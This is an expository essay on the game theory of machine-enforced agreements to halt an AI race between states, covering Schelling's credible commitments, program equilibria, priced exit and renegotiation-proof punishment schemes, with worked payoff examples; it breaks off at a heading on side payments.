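# Credible Commitment and Human Revision in Machine-Enforced Agreements

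## Why the power to undo an agreement weakens it

In a technology race, every participant would do better if all of them slowed down, but each keeps going because it expects the others to. States and companies are in such a race over artificial intelligence (AI), or believe they are. Researchers have proposed agreements to end it, but every proposal faces the same difficulty: a state that signs can later change its mind, and the other signatories know this when they decide how much to rely on its signature.

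One response is to remove the signatories' control over enforcement. In a machine-enforced agreement, software or hardware applies the terms, or responds to a breach of them, without a new human decision. A chip might shut down when its owner exceeds an agreed limit on computing, or a program might release a deposit to the state harmed by a breach. The purpose is to make the agreement harder to undo, but this also means that the terms keep operating after the people who wrote them no longer want them. A revision right, which is the power to amend, suspend or end the terms, keeps people in charge of the agreement but also lets a party escape its commitments.

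The theory behind this conflict comes largely from Thomas Schelling, an American economist. His central idea is the credible commitment, a promise or threat that others expect its maker to carry out even when the maker would then prefer not to. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993) that he got the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of a famous book on game theory. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he continually saw it in practice.

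### A race between two states

In this example, states A and B each decide in every round whether to hold back or race. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 1 instead of 0. B faces the same numbers, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The figures are illustrative, and the reasoning depends only on their order. A government that thought an all-out race was worse than losing one would put a number below 0 in the bottom right-hand cell. It would then rather hold back alone than join the race, and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

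Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, uses a game with the same structure to explain the purpose of promises. One player can safely move first if the other can bind himself to abstain. If they must choose at the same time, both need to be able to make enforceable promises.

Suppose A and B sign a treaty of restraint that either may leave at any time, without notice or penalty. The treaty leaves the payoffs in the table unchanged. A is better off leaving by 2 if it expects B to stay, and by 1 if it expects B to leave. B can work this out, so both race. This can happen even if neither government is treacherous, because a government that fears the other will give in to temptation makes the same choice as one that gives in itself.

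To change the outcome, the agreement has to change the payoffs. A penalty of more than 2 for racing would do this, because racing alone would then bring less than the 3 that comes from mutual restraint. But if a state would lose less by leaving the agreement than by accepting the penalty, it will leave. The effective penalty is then whatever the state loses by leaving. States that interact repeatedly do have a further reason to comply, and Schelling thought that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy the chance of later ones.

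### Schelling's account of commitment

A party can gain by giving up options. Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself", and he illustrated this with the sale of a house. The buyer would pay up to $20,000 and the seller knows it, so the seller has little reason to believe the buyer's claim that he will pay no more than $16,000. Suppose the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. His claim is now true, and a seller who sees the bet can take $16,000 or keep the house.

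Schelling also saw the weakness of this bet. The third person collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer him a modest sum to cancel the bet. A commitment of this kind shifts the bargaining to the third person, and it holds only to the extent that he is hard to reach or has his own reasons to refuse. Schelling imagined institutions whose success would depend entirely on a reputation for never renegotiating.

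Few real commitments are absolute. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* presents a formal model in which the power to commit comes from what a bargainer would lose by conceding and depends on what the bargainers have demanded. On that view, commitments bind to different degrees, and an exit price is one measure of how strongly they bind.

Commitments can be threats or promises. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) defined a threat as a declaration that, if the other party acts in a certain way, one will do something one would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. He preferred to define a promise as a commitment that the other party controls and can either enforce or release the promiser from. A promise burdens its maker when it works, because he then has to keep it, whereas a threat burdens its maker when it fails.

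An agreement to stop a race needs promises of restraint from each state and a threat to back them, such as a fine, lost access to chips or a return to racing. Schelling observed that a threat loses its purpose once it has failed to deter, and that both sides then have an interest in undoing it. The threatened state can foresee this, so any visible loophole weakens the threat before the time comes to carry it out.

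Schelling discussed two Cold War commitments, one with a loophole and one without, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his later book *Arms and Influence*. The Western powers had clearly bound themselves to defend West Berlin, where their troops stood, but their obligation towards the city as a whole was vague. When the Berlin Wall went up, they could interpret that obligation as not requiring force, and Schelling thought the Soviet leaders had probably expected them to. Quemoy, a small island near the Chinese mainland, posed the opposite problem. The United States had undertaken to defend the Nationalist government on Formosa (Taiwan), which also held Quemoy, and the Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek deepened the commitment by moving many of his best troops there. By 1958 Washington had an obligation that it may well have regretted and could not gracefully drop. But Schelling wrote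 that if a declaration could undo a commitment, the commitment would have been worthless in the first place.

### From stubborn agents to machines

A party that cannot trust itself to stand firm can hand the decision to someone nobody can persuade to give in. Schelling gave the example of a firm that passes debts it is owed to a collection agency and so never hears the debtors' pleas. Some of his examples were already mechanical. Time locks on bank vaults protect staff from threats, and some trucks carried signs telling robbers that the driver could not control the alarm or locks.

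Governments have tried something similar with standing orders. A Norwegian directive of 1949, which Schelling cited in *The Art of Commitment*, told officers to mobilise after an armed attack even without a government order, and to treat any order to stop as false. A Swiss order of 1940 told soldiers to regard any sign of surrender as enemy propaganda. Schelling thought these orders were meant for discipline and morale but might also deter, and he warned that such techniques could be quite dangerous. The Soviet Perimeter system for automated retaliation is similar, as are proposals for treaty-following AI agents, which would obey their state except where an order would breach a designated treaty.

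A machine has clear advantages over a human agent as a means of commitment. While it runs, nobody has to make a new decision to punish, and the moment when both sides would rather drop the matter can pass without a negotiation. It can act within seconds, before a cabinet has met or an offender has offered a deal. Its program can be written to ignore the harm of carrying out the threat, in which case appeals to that harm have no effect. Nobody can pay it to relent, whereas a modest sum tempted the third person in the house sale.

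Machine enforcement still involves people. Engineers build the machine, officials switch it on, and somebody may be able to switch it off, replace its software or cut its power. The seller who would have visited the third person can then visit whoever holds the password instead. The rival state must also be able to check that the machine works as described and has no hidden switch, because a commitment that the other side cannot see is, as Schelling put it, a needless surrender of flexibility. On his account, enforcement needs both an authority that will punish and the ability to tell whether punishment is due. Automation helps a good deal with punishing, but it helps to tell whether punishment is due only as far as the machine's sensors and definitions allow.

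### Why people want a way back

The people who write an agreement can get it wrong, and machine enforcement makes this more likely because the terms must refer to things a machine can measure. Schelling noticed the same problem with human enforcers. A credible threat leaves little room for judgment, so it has to be tied to visible acts, sometimes arbitrary ones. For example, a penalty might apply to carrying weapons when the worry is that people will use them. An AI agreement might similarly limit how much computing power a project can use, when the worry is what the resulting system can do. Such a limit would catch some harmless projects and miss some dangerous ones.

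Facts can also change after an agreement is signed. A limit that was sensible at signing becomes pointless if engineers learn to build the same system with a tenth of the computing, and harmful if it blocks work that a state suddenly needs to fight an epidemic. Voters also expect a new government to be able to change policy, but an agreement that nobody can revise binds it to its predecessors' decisions.

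Schelling used a small model to work out how much a threatener loses when threats misfire. The threatener gains 1 if the other side complies, gets 0 if it defies him and he does not punish it, and loses Y if he punishes it. The other side gets 0 if it complies, 1 if it defies him without being punished, and −X if it is punished. If π is the chance that punishment follows defiance, defiance brings (1 − π) − πX on average, so the threat deters only if π is greater than 1/(1 + X). Let P be the chance that the threat fails for some unrelated reason, perhaps because the threatener misjudged the other side's wishes or because the message never arrived. The threatener can then expect 1 − P − PπY. With X at 4, Y at 20 and P at one in ten, certain punishment leaves him with −1.1, which is worse than making no threat. A chance of punishment just above one in five still deters and leaves him with about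 0.5.

So making punishment certain can be a bad design even for the party that makes the threat. But human discretion is not necessarily a substitute for the lottery, which works because the threatener fixes the odds beforehand and cannot change them afterwards. By Schelling's argument about failed threats, people who were free to decide after the offense would be strongly tempted to spare the offender, and π could fall too low to deter anyone.

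A machine can also misread the terms and punish a state that has kept them. Schelling argued in *The Art of Commitment* that any coercive threat needs a matching assurance, since "One more step and I shoot" deters only a person who believes that he will be safe if he stops. Suppose, using the race payoffs, that a machine fines every state that races and, in a fraction q of rounds, mistakenly fines a state that is holding back. If the fine is c and the other state holds back, restraint is worth 3 − qc and racing is worth 5 − c, so the fine must exceed 2/(1 − q) to deter racing. It must also stay below 2/q, or both states would do better without the agreement, when each gets 1. Any fine between about 2.2 and 20 will work if the machine errs in one round in ten, but no fine will work if it errs in one round in two. A heavier fine leaves less room for error, and at a fine of 100, an error rate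 above 2 per cent makes the agreement worse than the race. A power to cancel wrongful fines would help a great deal, provided that its holders cancelled only those.

### Who holds the right to revise

Unilateral revision is any change one party can make alone, including withdrawal. If the parties can do this immediately and without penalty, A and B face the payoffs in the original table again. A penalty for withdrawing reduces the damage. A notice period, the time between announcing a withdrawal and being released from the terms, can also help if it gives the other state time to respond.

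Joint revision needs the consent of all parties, or of a set majority of them. It protects restraint better, since A cannot undo the agreement without B's consent, and B has no reason to exchange a payoff of 3 for a payoff of 1. But once A has raced and a penalty that would hurt both states is due, both may prefer to cancel it, and A can count on that from the start. A fine that A pays to B is less likely to be cancelled, because B would be giving up money.

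The parties can instead leave revision to an outsider, such as a court, an inspectorate or a committee of engineers who hold the keys. Schelling noted that players can turn a mediator into an arbitrator by irrevocably surrendering authority to him, but that they must then trust him or extract an enforceable promise from him. An outsider could correct a machine's error without letting either A or B back out alone. But both would have more reason to persuade, bribe or threaten the outsider than anyone else. The right to revise is also useless unless whoever holds it can understand what the terms do, decide in time and make the decision take effect.

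It is unclear whether any design can bind states tightly enough to end an AI race and still leave people a real right to revise the terms. If none can fully do both, it matters which kind of revision weakens restraint least, and what penalty or delay it would need to carry.

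## Theory of agreements that one party may leave

### Programs that read each other

A treaty between states A and B fails if either can leave immediately and without penalty, because A can race while B is still holding back. That would change if B's restraint depended directly on A's. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed how computers make this possible. Each player has a program decide for it. A program is both a set of instructions and a file, so another program can read it and compare it with its own text.

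Suppose each state submits a program that holds back if the other program is identical to it and otherwise races. The two programs match, so both hold back and each state gets 3. If A submits any other program, B's program detects the difference and races. A then gets 1 if its own program races and 0 if it holds back, so changing programs leaves A at least 2 worse off. The same is true for B. Tennenholtz called a set of programs a program equilibrium when no player can gain by submitting a different one. This equilibrium supports restraint in a single round, without a court or any prospect of later dealings. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the matching program back to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

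The payoffs in the table have not changed, but A can no longer get 5 by racing while B is restrained, because B's restraint ends when A's program changes.

Racing can be an equilibrium as well as restraint. If both programs race whatever they read, neither state gains by being the only one to hold back. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes more generally that players can reproduce an equilibrium of the original game by submitting programs that ignore each other. Tennenholtz also proved that programs can support a wide range of other outcomes. The players must be able to reach such an outcome by choosing their actions, possibly at random, and it must give each player at least the payoff that player could secure if the others tried to minimize it.

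In the race, each state can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by racing, so unequal agreements qualify as well as equal ones. Both states could submit the same program, under which B always holds back and A races with a probability of one in four, but which races if the other state's program differs. A's expected payoff would be 3.5 and B's would be 2.25, but B would get at most 1 by refusing.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) develops a similar result for many kinds of commitment devices, including lawyers, contracts and newspaper advertisements. The devices respond to each other rather than to the resulting actions, because conditions on actions can be circular. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. In the paper's divorce example, each spouse may hire a tough lawyer, who is always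 aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If both hire flexible lawyers, neither spouse can gain by switching to a tough one.

For any finite two-player game, Kalai and colleagues constructed a set of devices that can support every outcome giving both players at least their secure minimum. They also let each player decline to use a device and play the game directly. But only entry is voluntary, since the players make no further decisions once they have chosen their devices and so have no right to leave.

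Exact matching also rules out harmless revision. If A's engineers correct a spelling mistake in their program, the two files differ and both states race. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes alternatives that depend on the rival program's behavior rather than its text. One kind holds back if it can prove that the rival will hold back. Another, which builds on *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018), holds back with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the rival program and copies its action. When two programs of this second kind meet, each may simulate the other simulating it, but the chain of simulations ends once a simulated program reaches the ε case and holds back, and every program further up the chain copies it.

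A program that always races would get 5 from such a rival with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 1 + 4ε. This is less than 3 as long as ε is below one half, so restraint remains the better choice. A can now tidy its code without alarming B, provided the program behaves the same.

The method can fail when three or more states take part, because each simulation may have to start several others, and their number can grow without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, which calls Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle", proposes a more general version of the method. Even so, these programs tolerate only changes that do not affect a state's conduct. If A decides that the agreed limit on computing is too low and rewrites its program to allow more, B's program will react as it would to any other breach.

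### Secret and announced changes

Everything so far depends on B reading the program that A actually runs. Suppose A submits the matching program, waits until B's program has read it, and then secretly substitutes one that races. B holds back, and A gets 5 instead of 3. B can foresee this and has the same opportunity, so both make the substitution and both get 1, as they would if neither could read the other's program.

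Inspection helps if it is likely enough to catch the substitution in time. If B discovers the substitution with probability d before it takes effect, and then races, A's expected payoff from cheating is 5 − 4d. This is worse than restraint only if d is above one half. The required probability rises with the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 21 instead of 5, B would have to catch more than nine substitutions in ten.

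Inspectors would also have to look beyond the program. Tennenholtz noted that one computer can run the programs while something else carries out the chosen actions, so a state could run an honest program in public and race in a hidden laboratory. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how future AI systems might bind themselves, describes a similar problem in which a system might redesign itself to be easy for others to read, but it would still take a lot of work for them to check that it had not changed something in its surroundings beforehand. The essay also gives a reason to doubt that methods based on reading code suit current AI, which is that people cannot easily tell what such a system will do by examining its insides.

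How much a commitment can achieve is less clear if the rival cannot observe it. Kalai and colleagues cite Katz and Shapiro, who argued in 1985 that secretly delegating a decision to an agent could not really change the equilibrium. They also cite Fershtman and Kalai, who argued in 1993 that it could drastically change the payoffs under a stricter definition of equilibrium.

A change announced in advance, by contrast, gives A no advantage over B. Suppose A may replace its program at any time but must publish the new one, which takes effect only after a delay long enough for B to respond. B's program reads the replacement and races as soon as A does, so A gets 1 from the race instead of 3 from the agreement. A state therefore has no reason to give notice just to gain an advantage, but it can still leave if it comes to find the terms worse than a race.

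Notice periods in treaties can work this way even if they do not remove all surprise. If A races alone for a fraction x of the round before B reacts, A gets 1 + 4x, which is below 3 when x is less than one half. This assumes that A gains nothing permanent in that time and does not use the notice period to prepare in secret.

### Models of a priced exit

When B cannot respond quickly, a penalty for leaving can make up for some of the lost protection. Economists have studied such penalties in central banking, trade and personal saving.

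In central banking, a government may let inflation rise for a short-term gain, and the public knows it. One solution is to hand policy to a banker who dislikes inflation more than society does, while the government keeps the power to override him but incurs a penalty if it does. The model assumes that shocks to the economy arrive after the appointment, and that the government can choose both the banker and the size of the penalty. In ordinary times the penalty outweighs the benefit of an override, so the banker can keep inflation low, although he responds to shocks less than society would like. When an extreme shock would make an override worthwhile, the banker foresees the override and gives way. On these assumptions, a moderate penalty gives better results than full independence.

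A machine would not give way like this unless its designers had specified when it should. If it kept enforcing a treaty through an emergency, the state would have to pay the price of leaving, whereas the government in the model only has to be able to pay it.

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) studies escape clauses, which let a country temporarily suspend its obligations without breaking the agreement. In the model, two countries play a repeated prisoner's dilemma over trade barriers. In each round, political pressure at home changes the temptation to protect domestic firms. Neither government can observe the other's current pressure or predict its own in later rounds. A government can keep its barriers low, raise them and pay a penalty k, or raise them without paying, which ends cooperation for good.

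Rosendorff and Milner proved that it is an equilibrium for the government to comply when the temptation is below k and, when it is higher, to pay, escape for one round and then return to the agreement. The government will pay and return only if k is no greater than a threshold K, at which doing so is worth exactly as much as leaving for good. With the race payoffs, a breakdown lowers each state's payoff by 2 in every later round. If states value each round at 80 per cent of the one before, that loss is worth 8 today, so K is 8, leaving aside further emergencies.

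If the penalty is too low, governments use the escape clause constantly and the agreement achieves little. If it is above K, nobody uses the clause, and a large enough shock destroys the agreement. Between these extremes, Rosendorff and Milner showed that both countries can do at least as well with an escape clause as without one. Governments pay the penalty without being forced because they want to stay in the agreement. An international institution only has to check the payment and inform the other governments.

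Rosendorff and Milner observed that arms control treaties often lack escape clauses of this kind, although some allow withdrawal after notice. They suggested that unexpected domestic pressure matters less in arms control than in trade. Another possible explanation is that a country can tolerate a year of high tariffs but might never catch up after a year of unrestrained weapons building by a rival.

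Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, asked how much freedom people should leave to their future selves if they expect to be tempted to overspend. They assumed that a person will later learn something relevant that nobody else can verify, such as how urgently she needs money. If outsiders could verify it, a contract could release the money only when she really needed it, and she would not have to choose between commitment and flexibility.

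They found that when needs can't be verified, the best rule holds everyone whose need is above some level to the same spending limit. Left to themselves, people with the greatest needs would spend more than any real need could justify, so there is no reason to give them leeway. If the distribution of needs meets a certain condition, the best rule is a minimum level of saving, with complete freedom above it. Halac and Yared took a similar approach to governments that tend to overspend and face persistent shocks.

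Applied to a race, this result supports a hard ceiling on computing, with free choice below it, over a price for every excess. But the case against prices is weaker than it first appeared. Amador and colleagues had argued that when a person's need can take only two levels, the best rule never requires anyone to destroy money. *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, by Ambrus and Egorov, showed that it sometimes does, so a well-designed rule can include a cost that benefits nobody.

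### The range of prices that works

None of these models deals with a state that leaves an agreement for good in order to race, but much of their reasoning carries over. Let g be what a state gains by leaving to race, L what it loses by staying under bad terms, and c the exit price, all measured in the units of the race payoffs. A state whose only reason to leave is the race will stay if c is greater than g, and rivals who know this can trust it. A state that is suffering under bad terms will leave if c is less than L. The price therefore has to satisfy both conditions:

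g < c < L

Such an exit penalty exists only if bad terms would harm a state more than racing would benefit it. The penalty in Rosendorff and Milner's model also has to be neither too low nor too high, but it is meant to let governments under heavy pressure accept the penalty, break the rules for a while and return, whereas an exit penalty in a race has to stop states from leaving to gain an advantage.

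With the race payoffs, g is 2 if A can take B by surprise, since racing alone gives A 5 and restraint gives it 3. If B can respond before A gains anything, g is −2, and the agreement needs no exit price. A longer delay can therefore partly substitute for a higher exit price.

The gain from racing may also grow as the technology improves. In the following illustration, L is 6, c is 4, and g starts at 2 and grows by half each year.

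| Years after signing | Gain from leaving to race (g) | Does a price of 4 deter racing? | Prices that would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Yes | Between 2 and 6 |
| 1 | 3 | Yes | Between 3 and 6 |
| 2 | 4.5 | No | Between 4.5 and 6 |
| 3 | 6.75 | No | None |

By year two, a price of 4 no longer deters racing. The parties could raise it to 5, but by year three any price high enough to deter racing would also keep a state from leaving when the terms are bad. If g grows smoothly, a price of 4 stops working after about 1.7 years, and no price works after about 2.7.

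While g grows by half each year, doubling L to 12 would add only 1.7 years to the period in which some price works, and so would a notice period that halved g. Slower growth would add much more. If g grew by a tenth each year, some price would work for about eleven and a half years.

Even a well-chosen penalty for leaving does not protect rivals when a state leaves for good reason, because leaving to escape bad terms ends the mutual restraint just as surely as leaving to race. Allowing a state to leave temporarily, or to suspend only the faulty term, would do less damage.

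### What can break the condition

The parties to a real agreement would have to guess at g and L. A price has the advantage that a state can leave by paying it, without proving anything. If a state pays 4 to leave, leaving must be worth at least 4 to it, but the payment does not reveal whether the state is escaping bad terms or seeking a lead. If its rivals think that g could be anything up to 5 and L anything from 4 upwards, a price below 5 might not stop the state from leaving to seek a lead, and a price above 4 might trap it in bad terms.

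Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, examined the same difficulty in trade agreements where each government has private information about the political pressures on it. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) shows more generally that when players hold private information, conditional commitments can support only outcomes in which no player gains by misrepresenting their information.

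*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* shows that players can sometimes do better if they can reveal information conditionally. In a race, A's program might open the records of A's data centres only to a program that opened B's in return. This would help with facts that a state can demonstrate, such as how many chips it owns, but much less with how it would behave after leaving the agreement.

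An exit price also deters only if the leaver expects to pay it. If the other parties will waive it with probability w, the expected price falls from c to c(1 − w). With c at 4 and g at 2, an even chance of a waiver is enough to remove the deterrent. Even a party that stands to collect the price may waive it to bring the leaver back. A machine that automatically pays out a deposit makes a waiver harder, at least until the parties agree to reprogram it.

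Some governments will look for an easier way out. Under GATT, the postwar trade agreement, a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate foreign exporters or face retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner report that governments invoked this clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They invoked the easier anti-dumping rules, which deal with unfairly priced imports, more than 2,000 times after 1970. Governments also pressed exporters to accept nominally voluntary limits on their sales.

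GATT's members eventually banned these voluntary limits and made the official escape clause easier to use by suspending the right to retaliate for its first three years of use. An AI agreement with heavy penalties for leaving could have the same trouble with its exemptions. If it exempted medical research, for example, a state that wanted to race might describe its project as medical.

A lasting head start can make both a price for leaving and a notice period ineffective. The value g = 2 includes only the advantage from one round. If A's lead gave it an extra 2 in each of five rounds, g would be 10 before discounting, well above L = 6. A might also become strong enough to refuse to pay, so the parties would need to hold the money before A left. Notice protects B only if B can respond within A's breakout time, which is the time A needs after it stops complying to gain an advantage that the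 others cannot cancel.

### Commitment races

The ability to make binding commitments can also encourage haste. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considered agents that choose their actions entirely by the expected consequences. If a rival leaves such agents only bad options, they take the least bad, even if the rival acted maliciously. Kokotajlo argued that these agents want to make their own commitments as soon as possible, and sometimes commit too soon, with disastrous results.

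The lopsided agreement that gives A 3.5 and B 2.25 shows how this could happen. Suppose A irrevocably submits the program for this agreement before B has chosen anything. B can submit the same program and expect 2.25, or refuse and get no more than 1. If B looks only at the consequences, it accepts. B would like to do the same to A, so each state hurries to commit first, perhaps before it has worked out what the other would accept. If each submits a program in its own favour, the texts do not match, both states race, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it could have had.

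A right to revise would let them recover from this. After the clash, A could withdraw its own program and accept B's, which would raise its payoff from 1 to 2.25, less the exit price. A will do so if the price is below 1.25. But B can work this out too, so it has little reason to take A's demand as final and can hold out until A gives way.

*Open-minded updatelessness* proposes a narrower kind of revision. An "updateless" agent sticks to the plan that looked best at the outset, whatever it learns later. The open-minded version reconsiders when it discovers a possibility it had never thought of, and asks what it would have committed to had it known of that possibility from the start. If the agent had already allowed for a rival's refusal to give way, that refusal would not be a reason to reconsider.

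Critics objected that any way to revoke a commitment reduces its value. Defenders answered that the agent loses nothing by its own standards, because it is choosing what it would have chosen had it been more fully aware. A rival would still have to judge whether the agent had really discovered something new, which is harder to check than a line of code.

Another reply, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, would avoid the problem. It proposed that an agent could resist pressure from a rival's commitments by making its own commitments before simulating the rival. An April 2025 update reports a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but expresses hope that the method could still stop a small clash between two commitments from growing into a disaster.

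Commitments often need the other side's help, which may provide further protection against threats. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract binding him to kill his hostages. Similarly, the target of a threat has little reason to take part in a costly inspection that would make the threat credible. Both parties to a beneficial agreement, however, have a reason to cooperate with inspectors.

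The essay makes an exception for simple automatic devices, which an outsider can easily understand. According to the essay, these devices are well suited to destructive threats, but they often can't represent complex agreements, and they are inflexible when something unexpected happens. This is awkward for machine-enforced treaties, because a program simple enough for a rival to trust could also be simple enough to use for extortion.

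## Theory of agreements that all parties may change together

If a treaty can be changed only jointly, A cannot escape it without B's consent. This protection can fail after A breaches the treaty by racing for a round, because the punishment the treaty requires may hurt B as well as A, and the two states can then agree to cancel it.

An agreement is renegotiation-proof if the parties would not all prefer to cancel its punishments when the time comes to impose them. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, and Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, independently proposed the same basic definition.

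### Why both sides would forgive

Suppose the two states repeat the race with no set end, and each values a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ of the same payoff now. Economists call δ the discount factor. It is close to 1 for a patient state and close to 0 for one that cares little about anything beyond the current round.

A simple treaty might require both states to race forever after any breach. If A breaches, it gets 5 instead of 3 in that round, a gain of 2, and 1 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 2 each time. Those losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today, which is at least 2 when δ is at least 1/2, so a state that gives the next round at least half the weight of this one should be deterred, as long as it believes the threat.

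But after the breach, each state would get 3 per round if they agreed to forget it, and only 1 otherwise. A would propose this, B would accept, and A would keep its gain of 2. If A can foresee this, the threat does not deter it.

Ray (2006), in lecture notes also called *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, pointed out that the threat would work if the players could agree on a plan and then "turn off all conversation". If they can still talk after a breach, they will agree to cooperate again for the same good reasons they did at first, which undermines the original cooperation.

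### The definition

Let h be a history, meaning a record of everything both states have done so far. Let V_A(h) and V_B(h) be the average payoffs per round, weighted by δ, that A and B can expect if both follow the treaty from then on. Farrell and Maskin call a treaty weakly renegotiation-proof if neither state can ever gain by departing from it alone, and if there are no two histories h and h′ for which

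V_A(h) > V_A(h′) and V_B(h) > V_B(h′).

If both states did better after history h than after history h′, then on reaching h′ they would have a joint reason to act as if h had happened instead. The test rules out any such pair of histories. Racing forever after a breach fails the test because the treaty gives each state a payoff of 3 after a clean record and 1 after a breach.

Bernheim and Ray called the same property internal consistency. In Ray's notation, P is the set of all payoff pairs that the treaty can lead to, and ω(P) is the set that remains after removing every pair for which another pair in P gives both players more. The treaty is internally consistent if ω(P) = P.

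The definition is weak because it compares a treaty only with itself. A treaty that has both states always race meets it, since every history leads to the same payoffs. Farrell and Maskin therefore also defined a strong version, which requires that no other weakly renegotiation-proof treaty is ever better for both states. In some games no treaty meets this standard. Bernheim and Ray's alternative, as Farrell and Maskin describe it, accepts a set of agreements if, whenever a rival set beats it, it can beat that rival in turn, directly or through a chain of comparisons. At least one such set always exists.

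### Punishment by penance

A punishment that benefits the wronged side can repair the treaty. After A breaches, it holds back for one round while B races, and then both return to restraint. A gets 0 in that round and B gets 5. If A races instead of holding back, the punishment starts again.

This scheme must deter the breach and make A prefer penance to refusal. With one round of penance, A gains 2 from the breach and loses 3 in the next round, so deterrence requires δ to be at least 2/3. If A refuses the penance, it gains 1 immediately but gets 0 instead of 3 in the following round, so it accepts the penance if δ is at least 1/3. The deterrence condition is stricter, so it sets the minimum δ for the scheme.

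With two rounds of penance, A loses 3δ + 3δ² by breaching, which exceeds 2 once δ is above about 0.46. But a longer penance also gives A more reason to refuse it, because A has to wait longer for the return to restraint. If A refuses at the start, it gains 1 immediately and loses 3 two rounds later. It therefore accepts only if 3δ² is at least 1, which requires δ to be at least about 0.58. A third round would raise this minimum to about 0.69.

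| Response to A's breach | A's payoffs, starting with the breach | δ needed | Would both cancel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race for ever | 5, 1, 1, 1, … | 1/2 | Yes |
| One round of penance | 5, 0, 3, 3, … | 2/3 | No |
| Two rounds of penance | 5, 0, 0, 3, … | About 0.58 | No |

B refuses to cancel the penance because it gets 5 in each round of penance and would get 3 if it forgave A. No other agreement would be better for both states, so the scheme also meets Farrell and Maskin's stronger standard.

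A public coin toss can close the remaining gap between 0.58 and 1/2. If the states toss a fair coin after each round of penance to decide whether to return to restraint or repeat the penance, A is deterred and accepts the penance whenever δ is at least 1/2. In this game, joint revision therefore does not require the states to be any more patient.

In early versions of notes from 1983 and 1984, either Farrell or Maskin claimed that cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma could not survive renegotiation. Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that it could, using punishments that always benefit the punishing player. In a reply, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), Farrell and Maskin accepted the correction and confirmed that cooperation survives for the same discount factors as without renegotiation.

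Cooperation survives renegotiation unusually easily in the prisoner's dilemma. In Farrell and Maskin's model of two firms competing on price, a cartel that earns the full monopoly profit survives renegotiation only if each firm gets almost a third of it.

An AI race may be even less favourable. In the model, every round has the same possible payoffs, whatever happened before. If B could turn its round of racing into a permanent lead, A would be accepting something much worse than a payoff of 0 for one round, and might well refuse.

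### The lagging state

Penance also depends on B's ability to profit from racing alone. Suppose B is behind and has too few chips or engineers to gain much from a round in which A holds back, so B would get only 2.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

B is no longer tempted to breach the treaty, so the treaty now only has to restrain A. But after a breach by A, every punishment by racing hurts B. B gets 2 from a round of penance and 1 if both states race, but it would get 3 by forgiving A. A also prefers forgiveness, so the states cancel the punishment and A is free to breach again.

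More patience does not help. Farrell and Maskin proved that an agreement can be renegotiation-proof only if, for each player, there is a pair of actions that punishes that player without making the other worse off than under the agreement. In symbols, with v_A and v_B for the payoffs under the agreement, punishing A requires a pair of actions a with

c_A(a) ≤ v_A and g_B(a) ≥ v_B,

where c_A(a) is the most A could get by cheating while B plays its part, and g_B(a) is what B gets. In the original race, A holding back while B races passes easily, since c_A is 1 and g_B is 5. Here B can get 3 only when both states hold back, and A could then cheat and get 5. No pair of actions satisfies both conditions, so equal restraint fails for every value of δ.

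An unequal treaty can survive, however. Suppose that A may race alone in every second round, which gives it about 4 on average and leaves B with about 1.5. If A races in a round when it should hold back, B races alone in the next round and gets 2, which is more than its ordinary share, so B no longer wants to cancel the punishment. The treaty works if δ is at least 1/2 and B is also punished for failing to play its part, by an extra round in which A races alone.

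Evans and Maskin (1989) proved in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* that almost every two-player game has some efficient agreement that is weakly renegotiation-proof if the players are patient enough. This example shows that such an agreement need not be fair, since the weaker state can credibly punish the stronger only because the treaty treats the weaker state badly to begin with.

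In *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found a faulty step in Farrell and Maskin's proof that certain conditions are sufficient, and repaired the proof by making those conditions slightly stricter. The correction does not affect the examples here, because each state's options can be checked directly.

### Side payments

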